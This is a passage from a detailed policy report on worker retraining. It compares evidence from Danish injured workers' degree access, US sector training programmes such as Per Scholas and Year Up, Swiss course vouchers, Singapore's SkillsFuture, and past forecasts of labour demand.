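Two further checks in the 2023 working paper by Humlum, Munch and Plato support the comparison. Among people who had no accident, the two groups earned about the same and were equally likely to study. Injured workers over 55 also had similar outcomes whichever certificate they held, as expected, since almost nobody of that age went back to school. If carpenters simply coped better than gardeners, the difference should have appeared in these checks too.

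The main results are for craft workers. Ten years after the accident, direct entry had raised the share who had begun a degree by about ten percentage points. It had also raised average earnings in the whole group, including those who never studied, by about 10% of what they earned before the accident. If direct entry helped only the people who used it, the gain per additional student was

10% ÷ 0.10 = 100%

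of earlier earnings. The result looks too good to be true, but it fits what happened to these students and what would otherwise have happened to them. Without a degree they would have ended up entirely on disability benefits and earned nothing. With one, about 80% found work, and those who did earned 25% more than before they were hurt. Multiplying 0.80 by 1.25 gives 1.00, or the whole of their earlier earnings.

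The 25% compares the graduates' pay with their own pay a decade earlier, and other people's pay also rose over that decade. Humlum and colleagues estimate that the graduates who found work earned only about 5% more than they would have without the accident, a difference that could be due to chance. The degrees therefore restored their pay to roughly what it would have been, which no American programme has done for displaced workers.

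### Why the Danish degrees paid for themselves

Humlum and colleagues estimate that retraining a worker injured at 40 gains society about half a million dollars, and that the government recovers its spending four times over. Disability benefit explains most of this. It pays about $2,700 a month until retirement, and a graduate who finds work stops claiming it and starts to pay tax. Injured workers approved for retraining receive the same monthly amount while they study, and tuition is free. Supporting someone through a degree therefore costs the state little beyond the teaching if he would otherwise be on disability benefit.

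Only about 13% of injured workers had enrolled in any degree within ten years of the accident. Roughly 30% of people in their twenties and thirties enrolled, compared with 7% of those in their forties and almost nobody over 50, according to AEA's *Rebuilding careers* (2025), a summary of the study. More than 80% of those who started a degree finished it. Hardly anyone took shorter courses instead.

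Humlum and colleagues think many more workers should have enrolled. They estimate that the subsidy would pay for itself for about 36% of injured workers in their forties, and that the next person to enrol at that age would gain $110,000 over a lifetime. They do not know what held people back. They assume that the yearly gain from a degree follows the same pattern at every age under 50, so their estimates rely partly on results for younger workers who were keener to study.

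Care workers with direct entry to a degree such as nursing were no more likely to return to work after an injury than those without it. Nursing assistants, for example, can enter a nursing degree directly, but most nurses do physically demanding work in hospitals.

Successfully changing careers seems to benefit the worker's family too. In the original study, antidepressant use rose after an accident only among people who could not retrain. A follow-up, *Reskilling and Resilience* (Humlum and Plato, 2025), found that retraining prevented one case of depression for every three injured workers, and that the effect on their partners was just as large. Partners became more likely to work, and couples more likely to separate. Humlum and Plato suggest that some partners had felt obliged to stay. By their estimate, the effects on mental health and partners add 83% to the value of the higher earnings,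 though any such figure depends on the monetary value assigned to avoiding depression.

### From injury to automation

Humlum and colleagues argue that better access to degrees could also help manual workers who lose their jobs to machines or foreign trade, because injury, automation and trade all reduce what people can earn from physical work. The study supports this argument on several practical points: the workers in the study took three- or four-year degrees, built on what they already knew, and had enough money to live on while they studied.

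However, an accident changes only the worker, while automation can reduce demand for both the old occupation and the new one. The injured carpenter still understands buildings, and firms need as many construction architects as before. A bookkeeper could use her experience in an accounting degree, but the software that replaced her might also take over much of an accountant's work. She would then have trained for a job with the same problem as her old one, like the nursing assistant with a bad back who trains as a nurse.

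Only about 0.6% of Danish workers have an accident in a given year, so those who retrain hardly affect the wages of other graduates. Crowding out would be a bigger problem if automation eliminated an occupation across a whole country.

The biggest difference is that the injured Danes who studied gave up no wages, because they would have earned nothing otherwise. Most displaced workers can find another job at lower pay. Suppose a 45-year-old woman who used to earn $40,000 a year could now earn $28,000. Four years of full-time study would cost her $112,000 in wages. If the degree restored her old salary, she would gain $12,000 a year and break even a little more than nine years after graduating, at 58. This calculation leaves out tuition, which Danes do not pay, and the chance that she never finds a job at her old salary.

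The Danish workers also moved from physical jobs to mainly cognitive ones. That is a sensible way to avoid being displaced by industrial robots, but graduates' jobs are more exposed to AI than other people's. An office worker displaced by AI may already have a degree, and the study offers little evidence on what she should do next. It is more relevant to a 35-year-old warehouse worker whose local employers have automated, who would otherwise live on benefits, and whose experience counts towards a degree in a field that is still hiring. Even in Denmark, only about a third of injured workers had the qualifications to enter higher education directly.

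## Training for a chosen industry

Sector programmes try to move people into a new occupation much faster than a degree would. An organisation picks an industry that is hiring locally and asks its employers which skills they need. It selects applicants who seem able to learn those skills, trains them, often in six months or less, and helps them find a job in the industry. American community organisations began working this way in the late 1980s. American training adds roughly $1,000 a year to earnings on average, and the best sector programmes have added several times that.

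### How Per Scholas works

Per Scholas, a nonprofit founded in the Bronx, New York, trains people on low incomes for entry-level jobs in information technology, such as staffing a company's help desk. The philanthropic organisation Arnold Ventures describes two randomised trials of the programme in its *Evidence Summary for Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers* (2025). It also paid for the long-term follow-up of the second trial.

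Staff first screen applicants. In the first trial, people needed a high school diploma or its equivalent and had to read and do mathematics at the level of a 15-year-old. Staff turn away people who seem unlikely to finish the course and people so well qualified that they could easily find a job without it.

The course lasts 15 weeks and prepares trainees for certificates that employers across the industry recognise. Trainees also practise interviews and get help with their CVs. Local employers help shape the curriculum, and staff use their contacts with these firms to place graduates. In the second trial, staff kept in touch with people after they started work, to help them move up or quickly find another job if they lost the first. All this cost about $8,000 per participant in 2025 dollars.

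The first trial enrolled 443 people in the mid-2000s, when the course centred on computer repair. In the second year, people offered a place earned an average of $19,343, 32% more than the $14,680 earned by those not offered one. But participants reported their own earnings in interviews, and the study ended after two years.

### Ten years of earnings

The second trial ran for much longer and used official earnings records. Between June 2011 and June 2013, researchers randomly assigned 700 applicants to be offered a place or to join a comparison group, whose members could still train elsewhere. The applicants were 31 years old on average, 87% were men and 87% were unemployed. Nearly two-thirds had some education beyond high school. Among those offered a place, 78.5% completed the training within 18 months.

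People with an offer earned significantly more in every year from the second to the eighth. The table shows average annual earnings from the seventh year, not adjusted for inflation. The averages include people who had no job.

| Year | With an offer | Without an offer | Difference | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $40,928 | $35,806 | $5,123 | 14% |
| 8 | $41,039 | $35,573 | $5,466 | 15% |
| 9 | $41,561 | $39,075 | $2,486 | 6% |
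| 10 | $44,765 | $42,794 | $1,971 | 5% |

Over the ten years, people with an offer earned about $42,000 more, a gain of 16%. The researchers had to estimate earnings for two missing quarters in the sixth year, and they did not test the total for statistical significance because it combines two sources of records. Before discounting, this gain is about five times the cost of the programme.

The differences in years nine and ten are not statistically significant, but the effect may not have disappeared. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval for year ten of roughly −$3,600 to $7,600, which includes both zero and the year-eight gain. Arnold Ventures points out that people's earnings spread further apart as they age, which makes late estimates less precise.

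Chance is a less convincing explanation for the fall itself. The study followed the same people throughout, and someone who earns a lot one year usually earns a lot the next, so luck should not change the gap between the groups much from year to year. The gap narrowed because the comparison group's average earnings rose by about $7,200 between years eight and ten, while the Per Scholas group's rose by about $3,700. Years nine and ten came between mid-2019 and mid-2023, a period that included the pandemic and then a labour market in which less educated workers' pay rose quickly. The gain has probably shrunk without vanishing, but a few more years of records could easily overturn that conclusion.

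### The same model in other industries

The second trial was part of WorkAdvance, a project in which four organisations used the same model for different industries. It enrolled 2,564 people who were unemployed or earned less than $15 an hour. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) compared the results over the second and third years.

| Organisation | Industry | Rise in share working in the industry | Rise in earnings | Common job among trainees, with its average annual pay |
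|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per Scholas, New York | Information technology | 42 points | 31% | Computer support specialist, $48,959 |
| Towards Employment, Ohio | Health care and manufacturing | 18 points | 12% | Personal care aide, $13,026 |
| Madison Strategies, Tulsa | Transport and manufacturing | 23 points | 6% | Lorry driver, $30,464 |
| St. Nicks Alliance, New York | Environmental clean-up and pest control | 11 points | −1% | Pest control worker, $27,193 |

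When each organisation's results are taken separately, only the earnings gain at Per Scholas is statistically significant. All four organisations moved people into the industry they had chosen, but some of those industries paid more than others. St. Nicks trained people in pest control and hazardous material removal, which paid about the same as the industries where its other participants worked. Its programme also cost more than Per Scholas's, at $7,527 per participant against $4,459, after subtracting the cost of the comparison group's services.

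A provider's experience may also affect results. Per Scholas had run its programme for years, while Towards Employment and Madison Strategies largely built theirs for the study. The latter two at first tried to place about half their participants in jobs before training them, but dropped this approach in 2012 because it seemed to work badly. People who joined after the change gained more, although the difference could be due to chance.

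*Employment and Earnings Effects of the WorkAdvance Demonstration After Seven Years* (Kanengiser and Schaberg, 2022) found no significant effect on average earnings at the other three organisations in the seventh year. Two of them, St. Nicks and Towards Employment, did raise the share of people earning at least $40,000. This may reflect slow career progress for some of their trainees, but average earnings are the better measure of what the spending achieved.

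### Year Up and Project QUEST

Year Up takes low-income people aged 18 to 24 who have finished high school but are neither studying nor working full time. They spend six months in class, learning technical and office skills for information technology and finance, and six months as interns, often at large firms. They receive a small weekly allowance throughout. The programme cost $28,290 per participant in 2014 dollars, according to Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for Year Up's Original Model* (2026), but employers paid 59% of this in fees for the interns.

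A trial of a sector programme in eight metropolitan areas randomly assigned 2,544 people to be offered a place or not. In the seventh year, those offered a place earned an average of $35,589, compared with $27,338 for the others, a gain of $8,251 or 30%. The effect had not shrunk since the early years and was significant in seven of the eight areas. This is the strongest result for any sector programme, because it doesn't depend on one unusually good office or one local labour market. The estimated net benefit to society was $33,884 per person, even if the gain stopped after seven years.

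Project QUEST in San Antonio, Texas, takes longer to raise earnings. It supports people on low incomes through one to three years of full-time community college study for health care jobs such as nursing. Straight Talk on Evidence, a series of reviews of social policy trials, reports on a trial that randomly assigned 410 people between 2006 and 2008 either to an offer of this support or to a comparison group. At first, those offered support earned less than the comparison group because they cut their hours or stopped working to study. By the ninth year, they earned $5,490 more, a gain of 20%. Katz and colleagues put the gain in the eleventh year at 15%.

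Because of the early losses, QUEST pays back more slowly than its later results suggest. The total gain over nine years was $20,753, an average of about $2,300 a year. The programme cost about $11,700 per person, and the colleges had costs of their own.

### Why the graduates earn more

In the latest year available when Katz and colleagues wrote, the earnings gains were 12% for WorkAdvance as a whole, 15% for QUEST and 34% for Year Up. Most of the gains came from better-paid jobs. In WorkAdvance, an offer of a place raised the number of quarters with any earnings by 5% and total earnings by 13%. For the extra quarters to explain the whole gain, people would have had to earn about $15,700 in each of them, while the comparison group averaged about $5,800 in the quarters when it worked.

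The later results fit this account. At Per Scholas, 81% of applicants offered training had a job in the third year, compared with 75% of those who were not, but from the fifth year the two groups were about equally likely to be working. Year Up also had no effect on employment in the seventh year. Most of these applicants could find an ordinary job on their own, but the programmes got them into occupations that would otherwise have been hard to enter.

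Sector programmes work partly because they teach general skills that many firms in an industry can use. Employers teach too few of these skills because they fear that other firms will poach the workers they train. A certificate also lets a worker prove her skills to the next employer. At Per Scholas, an offer of training raised the share of people with a relevant certificate from 8% to 54%.

A programme that firms trust can also vouch for applicants who could do the work but would never get an interview, because they have no degree and know nobody in the industry, or because employers discriminate against them. Vouching alone probably would not be enough, since Towards Employment and Madison Strategies had poor early results when they placed people in jobs before training them. That evidence is limited, though, because they did not choose at random who trained first.

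Programmes might also benefit from a temporary shortage of workers. When an industry suddenly needs more technicians, the first people to train earn a premium, which shrinks as more people train. Katz and colleagues thought this less likely to be the main explanation, because the gains had lasted from five to eleven years. But they wrote before results were available for Per Scholas's ninth and tenth years. The decline in those years is consistent with a temporary shortage, though it may also reflect how quickly the value of particular computing skills changes.

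Results from later programmes support the emphasis on training and pay. A manufacturing programme in Illinois raised second-year earnings by 28%. Three health care programmes, including one in San Diego and one in Seattle, had no detectable effect on earnings within three years. Their participants received little more training than the comparison groups, who found courses elsewhere. The programmes also seem to have aimed at lower-paid jobs than QUEST did. Another health care programme, at a community college in Arizona, greatly increased the number of people with qualifications but had not raised their earnings by the third year. That may have been too early to judge, because QUEST had no clear effect by then either.

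### What screening does to the results

The Stochastic Parrot cites estimates from Roodman and Massenkoff's review for Anthropic that sector programmes raise discounted lifetime earnings by $60,319, compared with $14,146 for ordinary training. But Per Scholas and three other programmes admit only about one applicant in five, according to The Stochastic Parrot.

Selection on this scale does not bias the trials, because the lottery takes place after the screening, but it would bias a simple comparison between graduates and the general public. Suppose 1,000 people apply and staff accept 200. A lottery offers 100 of them a place, and those 100 later earn $5,000 a year more, on average, than the other 100. Everyone in both groups passed the same tests and interviews, so their ability and motivation cannot explain the difference. The offer therefore raised earnings by $5,000 a year for the kind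 of person the programme admits.

The trial contains no information about the 800 people whom staff rejected. If the course would have done nothing for them, admitting everyone would produce an average gain of $1,000, the same as an ordinary public programme. If they would have gained half as much as the others, the average would be $3,000. Measuring their gain would require a lottery for places among people who fail the screen.

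For the same reason, the gap between $60,319 and $14,146 does not reliably measure how much better sector training is. Each trial was randomised, but none randomly assigned people between a sector programme and an ordinary one. Some of the gap probably comes from whom the programmes admit. The larger figure is also a projection over a working life, so it depends on whether gains such as those at Per Scholas last.

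Screening may itself be part of why the programmes work. The comparison group at Per Scholas also passed the screen, but staff did not tell employers that they had. If firms hire graduates partly because they trust the selection, a programme that admitted everyone would lose some of that trust, and even its best trainees would gain less.

A program that selects applicants strictly may not have a large effect, because able and determined people may do well without it. Most applicants whom the Per Scholas lottery turned down were unemployed when they applied, but ten years later they earned $42,794 on average. A before-and-after comparison would have overstated the course's effect by including earnings that graduates would mostly have had without it.

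The admission rules also exclude many of the workers governments have in mind when they talk about automation. WorkAdvance accepted only people with family incomes below twice the federal poverty line. A bookkeeper who lost a $60,000 job might have had too much household income, or too many qualifications, to get in. If she did get in and earned the year-ten average for people offered a place, she would still make about $15,000 a year less than in her old job.

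### Copying the Center for Employment Training

In the 1980s, two large trials each tested several training programmes, and in both, only the Center for Employment Training (CET) in San Jose, California, raised employment and earnings substantially. One trial was of young people who had dropped out of high school, and the other was of single mothers from minority groups. CET trained people full time in a setting like a workplace, involved local employers in the teaching and taught reading and arithmetic as part of the job skills. Unlike Per Scholas, it did little screening, so a programme can apparently succeed without turning most applicants away.

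The Department of Labor then paid for an attempt to repeat this success at 12 sites. *The Challenge of Repeating Success in a Changing World* (Miller, Bos and colleagues, 2005) reports the final results. Between 1995 and 1999, the researchers randomly assigned more than 1,400 young people who had left school. Only four sites put the whole model into practice, all of them established California centres run by CET. Four of the 12 sites closed before the study ended, and three others struggled to keep going. Several sites had no close relationships with local employers and could not find suitable jobs for their trainees.

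Across all 12 sites, the programme had no effect on employment or earnings. It also had no lasting effect at the four sites that copied the original model closely, so poor copying cannot fully explain the result. People offered a place at these four sites averaged 298 hours of skills training in the first year, compared with 80 hours in the comparison group. By the end of that year, 45% had a training certificate, compared with 14% of the comparison group. Young women gained at first and young men lost, but neither effect remained after four and a half years.

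Miller and colleagues think that conditions had changed since the 1980s. The new trial included high school graduates as well as dropouts, and it took place during the boom of the late 1990s. In the fourth year, 84% of the comparison group at the sites that replicated the program faithfully had jobs, which left little room to raise employment. California's community colleges also offered many other courses, some of them modelled on CET. For these reasons, the new trial's failure does not disprove the earlier success in San Jose.

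Some of the training may have been worth little. Many people with certificates never found a job in the industry they had trained for, and the certificates themselves did not seem to raise earnings. A significant proportion of those interviewed after four and a half years did not remember taking the training or receiving a certificate.

Year Up had a similar result when it tested a cheaper version of its programme, which had no effect on earnings after three years. The organisations are also fragile. QUEST nearly closed in 2010 for lack of money, although people in its trial later earned much more than the comparison group. AEI's *Expanding economic opportunities through evidence based sector training* proposes larger programmes, which depend on stable funding and on keeping closely to the original model. The CET trial suggests that both conditions are hard to meet, and that meeting them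 may still not be enough if the local labour market is different.

### How far the success can spread

Reviewers disagree about how much weight to put on the good results. Brookings' *Do sectoral training programs work?* describes the effects in several rigorous trials as large and lasting. Straight Talk on Evidence presents the second Per Scholas trial as a successful replication of the first. Arnold Ventures gives Year Up its top rating but places Per Scholas one step lower, because both Per Scholas trials took place in the Bronx, and it wants to see results from a trial outside New York. Arnold Ventures' standard is more useful for a government deciding whether to pay for the Per Scholas programme in another city. The second trial showed that the same organisation could succeed again a decade later with a different course, but not that another organisation could.

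New evidence suggests that results vary even when the programme stays the same. *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins* (Chetty, Fogel and colleagues, 2026) used anonymised tax records for all American adults from 1999 to 2025 to make a very large matched comparison. A machine-learning model predicted what each trainee would have earned without the programme, based on the records of people with similar work histories and backgrounds who lived in similar places. The researchers checked this method against 37 randomised trials and found it about as accurate as the trials themselves.

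They then applied the method to places and years that no trial had covered. A single programme's effects differed substantially between locations and over time. Programmes that got more people into jobs in the chosen industry raised earnings most, and the gains lasted after people left their first job. This agrees with the WorkAdvance results, though Katz worked on both studies, and Raj Chetty leads an organisation that uses these methods to invest in training programmes. If the method proves reliable, a government could check each site every few years instead of relying on a trial from another city.

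Roodman and Massenkoff recommend rapidly expanding one leading programme for a specific group of workers and measuring the results rigorously. A large expansion would also test whether graduates crowd out other workers, which none of the sector trials measured. Katz and colleagues expect little crowding out, because the programmes aim at industries that are short of workers and because anyone who loses a post to a graduate probably has the qualifications to find a similar one. That is reasonable when a few hundred people a year train for help-desk jobs in New York, but it would be much less certain if a government sent tens of thousands of displaced workers into the same occupation at once.

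## Subsidised courses for people still in work: Switzerland and Singapore

Sector programmes mostly take people who are unemployed or badly paid. A government can also subsidise courses for people who still have a job, hoping that they will never need retraining. A bookkeeper who takes an evening class in auditing keeps her wages, so she loses little more than free time to lock-in. If software later does the bookkeeping, she may be able to move to another post in the same firm, as many German factory workers did when robots were introduced.

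The main risk is that the subsidy pays for courses that people or their employers would have bought anyway, which economists call deadweight. Firms may buy too little training because they fear that rivals will poach the workers they train, but they still buy a lot of it. Suppose 100 people each use a $1,000 voucher, and 60 of them would have taken a course without it. The government has spent $100,000 to train 40 extra people, or $2,500 each, but anyone who judged the scheme by the number of vouchers used would credit it with training all 100.

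### The Swiss voucher lottery

Researchers in Switzerland measured this risk with an experiment in 2006. The national labour force survey was about to drop thousands of people to save money. The researchers randomly chose 2,437 of them, all aged 20 to 60, to stay in the survey. In January each received a voucher for 200, 750 or 1,500 francs (a franc was worth roughly a dollar), with the amount also chosen at random. The voucher could pay for any course that began by July. Neither the recipients nor the comparison group of about 14,000 other people in the survey knew about the experiment.

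Only 449 people, or 18.4%, used their voucher. Schwerdt, Messer and colleagues (2011), in *Effects of Adult Education Vouchers on the Labor Market*, report that the average course lasted 42 hours. About 40% of the courses related directly to a job, 28% taught a foreign language, 21% taught computing and only 10% were leisure courses.

*Money Matters* (Messer and Wolter, 2009) found that about 40% of the voucher group took a fee-based course that year, compared with 34% of the comparison group. The vouchers raised participation by only about six percentage points, but many more than 6% of recipients used one, so most users must have been people who would have taken a course anyway. The table gives the estimates per 100 people who received a voucher.

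| Highest education | Used it for a course they would have taken anyway | Used it for an extra course | Share of used vouchers that added nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory school | 3.7 | 6.1 | 38% |
| Vocational training | 9.4 | 5.0 | 65% |
| University entrance diploma | 5.5 | 13.7 | 29% |
| Non-academic tertiary degree | 16.6 | 7.7 | 68% |
| University degree | 19.6 | 1.8 | 91% |
| Everyone | 10.0 | 6.5 | 61% |

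The figures for individual groups are rough. Only about 200 university graduates with a voucher answered the survey, so their figure of 1.8 could easily be several points too low or too high.

Even the overall figure is uncertain. Schwerdt and colleagues estimated that course-taking rose by 12 percentage points, not six. They counted only people who also answered the survey in 2007, and keen course-takers were somewhat more likely to keep answering, which may explain part of the difference. If 12 points is right, about a third of the used vouchers did not lead to extra course-taking. The results for the 200-franc voucher also differ. Messer and Wolter found no significant effect on course-taking, whereas Schwerdt and colleagues found a ten-point rise in the share of people taking a course at their own expense.

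### Did the vouchers replace employers' training?

*The impact of an adult education voucher program* (Schwerdt, Messer and colleagues, 2012), the final version of the study, concludes that the vouchers seem to have crowded out training paid for by firms. *How to evaluate case study*, a British summary of the paper by What Works Growth, reports that almost 20% of voucher users took their course instead of one their employer would have paid for.

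The earlier papers give a different interpretation. In the 2011 version, the vouchers raised the share of people who took a course at their own expense by 14.8 points and lowered the share who took only employer-paid courses by 2.8 points. The second number is 19% of the first, which may be the source of the "almost 20%". But someone who kept her employer's course and added one of her own would also leave the "only employer-paid" group. The share of people with at least one employer-paid course did not differ significantly between the voucher and comparison groups, and Messer and Wolter found no effect on employers' funding. The evidence that vouchers replaced employer-paid training is therefore weak. A permanent scheme might still replace more of it, because employers had no time to react to a voucher that lasted six months.

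### Effects on pay and employment

A year later, in 2007, both groups earned an average of 39.5 francs an hour. After adjustment for small differences between the groups, the voucher's estimated effect on employment was also almost exactly zero.

This result says more about the voucher than about the courses. The trial makes an average pay rise of more than about 1% among voucher holders unlikely. But only about 11 in every 100 took a course because of the voucher, so a 1% average rise would mean a gain of

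1% ÷ 0.11 = 9%

for each of them. A whole year of community college did about that much for displaced men in Washington State, and nobody should expect it from 42 hours.

A much smaller gain could justify the cost. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year at 39.5 francs an hour earns 79,000 francs, so a 1% rise would repay a 1,500-franc course in about two years. Averaged over everyone with a voucher, that rise would be about 0.1%, which the trial could not have detected. The courses may have been worth taking, but the vouchers clearly did not greatly improve recipients' prospects on average.

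The trial also shows how much selection bias affects this field. People who had paid for their own course earned 6.8% more the next year than others of the same age, sex and nationality. Adjusting for education, past wages and type of job cut the difference to 1.5%. The lottery estimate was −1%, with a wide margin of error.

Schwerdt and colleagues conclude that less educated people are the most likely to benefit, but they base this mostly on comparisons without random assignment. In those comparisons, people with only compulsory schooling earned 6.9% more after a course, people with vocational training earned 2.5% more, and university graduates earned slightly less. In the lottery, the estimated effect of a voucher on average pay was −2.5% for people with compulsory schooling and 1.5% for those with vocational training, and neither is statistically significant. What Works Growth therefore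 goes too far in calling the trial very high quality evidence that vouchers help the low-skilled.

### SkillsFuture in 2026

Singapore runs a far larger scheme, SkillsFuture, which began in 2015. Every citizen gets a S$500 credit for courses on turning 25, and those who were already older in 2015 got it then. (A Singapore dollar is worth roughly three-quarters of a US dollar.) In 2024, people aged 40 and over got another S$4,000 to spend on any of about 7,500 courses chosen for their relevance to jobs. The state also pays up to 90% of the fees for some courses.

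Time is often a bigger obstacle than fees for people in mid-career, so in 2025 Singapore's government added an allowance for full-time study. It pays half of a trainee's average income, up to S$3,000 a month, according to Temasek Polytechnic, a local college. Since March 2026, part-time students have been able to claim S$300 a month.

About 606,000 people in Singapore took state-supported training in 2025, up from 370,000 in 2015, and SkillsFuture Singapore's *More Than 1 in 2 Eligible Singaporeans Aged 30-75 Utilised SkillsFuture Credit* (2026) reports that 247,000 were sent by their employers. The newer support for mid-career workers has reached fewer people. In a ministerial speech, *MOE Committee of Supply Debate 2026 Response*, Puthucheary (2026) said that just over 60,000 people had used the S$4,000 credit by March 2026. Only about 5,300 people received the full-time allowance in 2025.

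These figures do not measure how much training the credits added. A S$500 top-up from 2020 expired at the end of 2025, and more people used their credit that December than in an average month before it. Some of them probably used it only to avoid losing the money. Messer and Wolter point out that launching vouchers for everyone at once leaves no comparison group. But the S$4,000 credit has an age limit, so researchers could compare people just below and just above 40, much as Hyman and his co-authors did with American wage insurance.

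In *Future Plans Towards Education and Training Initiatives* (2025), Singapore's Ministry of Education describes the S$500 credit as a way to encourage lifelong learning, including courses that people take out of personal interest. The credit could therefore serve its purpose even if it raised wages little, but it would then be a poor response to automation.

### Singapore's evidence on wages

The agency that ran SkillsFuture regularly publishes surveys of trainees, and in 2025, 73% of respondents said that training had improved their work to a large extent. The agency also reports that 51% of the 15,000 people who finished a career transition course between June 2022 and June 2025 found a new role within six months. Neither figure has a comparison group.

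In Singapore's Career Conversion Programmes, a firm hires someone from another field and then trains them. The Ministry of Manpower reports in *Written Answer to PQ on Effectiveness of SkillsFuture programmes* (2026) that about nine in ten participants stayed employed for at least two years. This high rate is unsurprising because all of them had a job before the training began.

Government economists made more careful estimates in *Returns to Singapore Workforce Skills Qualifications (WSQ) Training*, published in the Economic Survey of Singapore. They compared people who earned a national work qualification between 2011 and 2014, mostly before SkillsFuture existed, with similar people who trained two years later and so were presumably just as motivated. In the year after training, those who had completed short modules earned 0.8% more, and those with a full qualification earned 5.8% more.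 Trainees who had been out of work were about three percentage points more likely to have a job.

Using later trainees as the comparison group helps control for motivation but introduces bias from Ashenfelter's dip. Suppose one clerk trains in 2012 and another in 2014, and the study compares their pay in 2013. If the second clerk enrolled because her pay fell in 2013, the first will seem to have gained from training even if her course taught her nothing. The employment estimate has a similar problem, since people who had found work by 2013 had less reason to train in 2014. Both estimates are probably too high, and for the short modules the true effect on pay could be zero.

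Longer training again looks better in other government studies. Adults who completed a post-diploma course earned 4.6% to 10.8% more than their control groups, according to the Economic Survey of Singapore (2024). Young graduates who combined further study with a job earned 6% to 11% more than those who went straight into work. The Economic Survey of Singapore puts the gain from the Career Conversion Programmes at 2.5% in the first year and about 6% in each of the next four. These estimates combine the effects of the training and of being placed in a new job.

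The Economic Survey of Singapore (2021) looked at firms instead of workers. It found that when the share of local staff a firm sent for training rose by ten percentage points, the firm's labour productivity rose by 2.2% over two years and its revenue rose by 0.7% over four years. Some of the benefit of training may therefore go to employers, who would then have a reason to pay for it themselves.

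Research from outside the ministries is less encouraging about pay. Chia, Ang and Lee (2025), in *Drivers of Skills Accumulation in Singapore*, followed 2,004 people surveyed by the Institute for Adult Learning in 2017 and 2021. They compared each person's results across the two surveys, which removes the effect of fixed traits such as ability. Training alone brought no significant wage gain, although it was associated with greater job security and better prospects, especially for people without a diploma. The method cannot account for changes between the surveys, such as a new ambition or a threat of redundancy. The study also covers training in general, so it does not isolate the effect of the credits.

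### Courses that teach employees to use AI

In March 2026 Singapore began offering free AI classes to small and medium-sized firms, through large companies in the same industries. It expects to reach about 2,000 employers over three years. An AI course could affect whether employees use the technology, how much they get done and what they earn, but a gain in one may not lead to a gain in the next.

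A member of parliament in Singapore asked whether the government tracked wages after AI-related courses. In *Outcomes and Effectiveness of AI-Related SkillsFuture Programmes* (2026), the Ministry of Education replied that 44% of the 8,000 people who had finished a career transition course in information and communications technology found a new role within six months. The ministry had not tracked their wages, because many factors affect pay, and it generally does not track job placement after short courses.

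The ministry makes a better argument in *Reporting CET Employment Outcomes* (2025), which is that a course may help someone keep a job she would otherwise have lost. The course would then have worked even though her pay did not rise. But that benefit would also show up in a comparison with people who did not take the course, because more of them would lose their jobs. Since the free classes are starting in stages, the government could choose by lottery which firms go first and compare their employees' wages with those of employees in firms still waiting.

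### Why less educated workers use credits less

In Switzerland, 26% of people with a tertiary education used their voucher, compared with 17% of those with upper secondary education and 9% of those with only compulsory schooling. Money was probably not the main obstacle, since the largest voucher covered the full price of an average course and most people who received one still did not use it. Lack of information does not seem to explain the low use either. Half the recipients could call a professional adviser free of charge, but they used their vouchers no more often than the others. They had to make the call themselves, so the experiment did not test the effect of advisers approaching people.

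Messer and Wolter suggest that studying takes more effort for people who did less of it when young. Some may also expect, perhaps correctly, that a course would not raise their pay. Chia and colleagues found that people train more when their job keeps requiring them to learn, and such jobs often go to the better educated. A cleaner whose duties never change has little use for a course unless it leads to a different job.

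Singapore's allowance replaces only part of the income workers lose when they take time off to study. A worker who earns S$2,400 a month would get S$1,200 while studying full time, and few people on that wage can live on half of it.

Targeted schemes can reach low-paid workers. In 2010 Singapore introduced a programme to encourage them to take work qualifications. Between 2011 and 2014, low-wage workers made up 38% of the people who completed short modules, compared with 25% of people who did not train. Messer and Wolter recommend denying vouchers to highly educated people. This would cut waste but would not by itself bring in less educated people, nine in ten of whom left the Swiss voucher unused.

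## How forecasts of jobs and skills have turned out

Singapore subsidises about 7,500 mid-career courses for their relevance to jobs. Choosing these courses requires a forecast, because a course lasts months or years and its value depends on what employers want afterwards. The forecast also has to extend well beyond the end of the course, because the average American programme takes about 17 years to cover its cost when later earnings are discounted at 3% a year. A skill taught today would therefore have to keep its value into the 2040s.

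It is easy to misjudge which skills will be needed. The American programme of 1962 trained people for machine shops and offices shortly before computers took over much of the routine work there. Governments and economists have kept making forecasts, and many are now old enough to check against what happened.

### Planning the number of engineers

In the early 1960s the OECD, which advises its mostly rich member countries on economic policy, made one of the first large attempts to forecast the need for skills. Its Mediterranean Regional Project tried to estimate how many graduates of each kind Greece, Italy, Portugal, Spain, Turkey and Yugoslavia would need over fifteen years to meet their growth targets.

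Willems (1996), in *Manpower forecasting and modelling replacement demand*, sets out the method, which economists call the manpower requirements approach. A planner took the output target for an industry and divided it by the output he expected from each worker, which gave the number of workers. He split them into occupations using fixed ratios, such as four engineers for every hundred workers, and used further ratios to turn occupations into qualifications. For engineers in one industry, the calculation is

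engineers needed = (target output ÷ output per worker) × engineers' share of workers

Suppose a country's machinery industry produces $1 billion a year with 50,000 workers, or $20,000 per worker, and 2,000 of them are engineers. The government wants output of $1.6 billion in ten years. A planner expects output per worker to reach $25,000 by then, and 600 of today's engineers to retire. The table shows the plan and two ways it could go wrong.

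| | Output per worker | Engineers' share | Workers | Engineers | New graduates needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plan | $25,000 | 4% | 64,000 | 2,560 | 1,160 |
| Better machines | $32,000 | 4% | 50,000 | 2,000 | 600 |
| Better machines that need more engineers | $32,000 | 6% | 50,000 | 3,000 | 1,600 |

In the second row, output per worker grows by 4.8% a year instead of 2.3%. The industry meets its target, but nearly half the new graduates have no engineering job. In the third row, the same machines also change the mix of workers, and the country trains too few engineers. Automation can therefore lead to either a surplus or a shortage of engineers, and planners have to decide how many to train years before they know which.

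### Why the plans missed

In 1973 the economists Bashir Ahamad and Mark Blaug published a review of ten forecasting exercises from eight countries, including Canada, France, India and Thailand. *An overview of occupational forecasting in OECD countries* (Hughes, 1994) cites it among the evaluations that showed how hard it was to forecast accurately enough to match graduates to jobs. Those evaluations also found that the link between education and occupation was much looser than planners had assumed.

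Ahamad and Blaug pointed out that planners need long-term forecasts because training takes a long time, but forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they extend. Willems concludes that medium-term forecasts are the best compromise. The problem is less serious for short courses. A government can wait for welders' wages to rise before it pays for more welding classes, but if it waits for a shortage of nuclear engineers before training more, the shortage will last for years.

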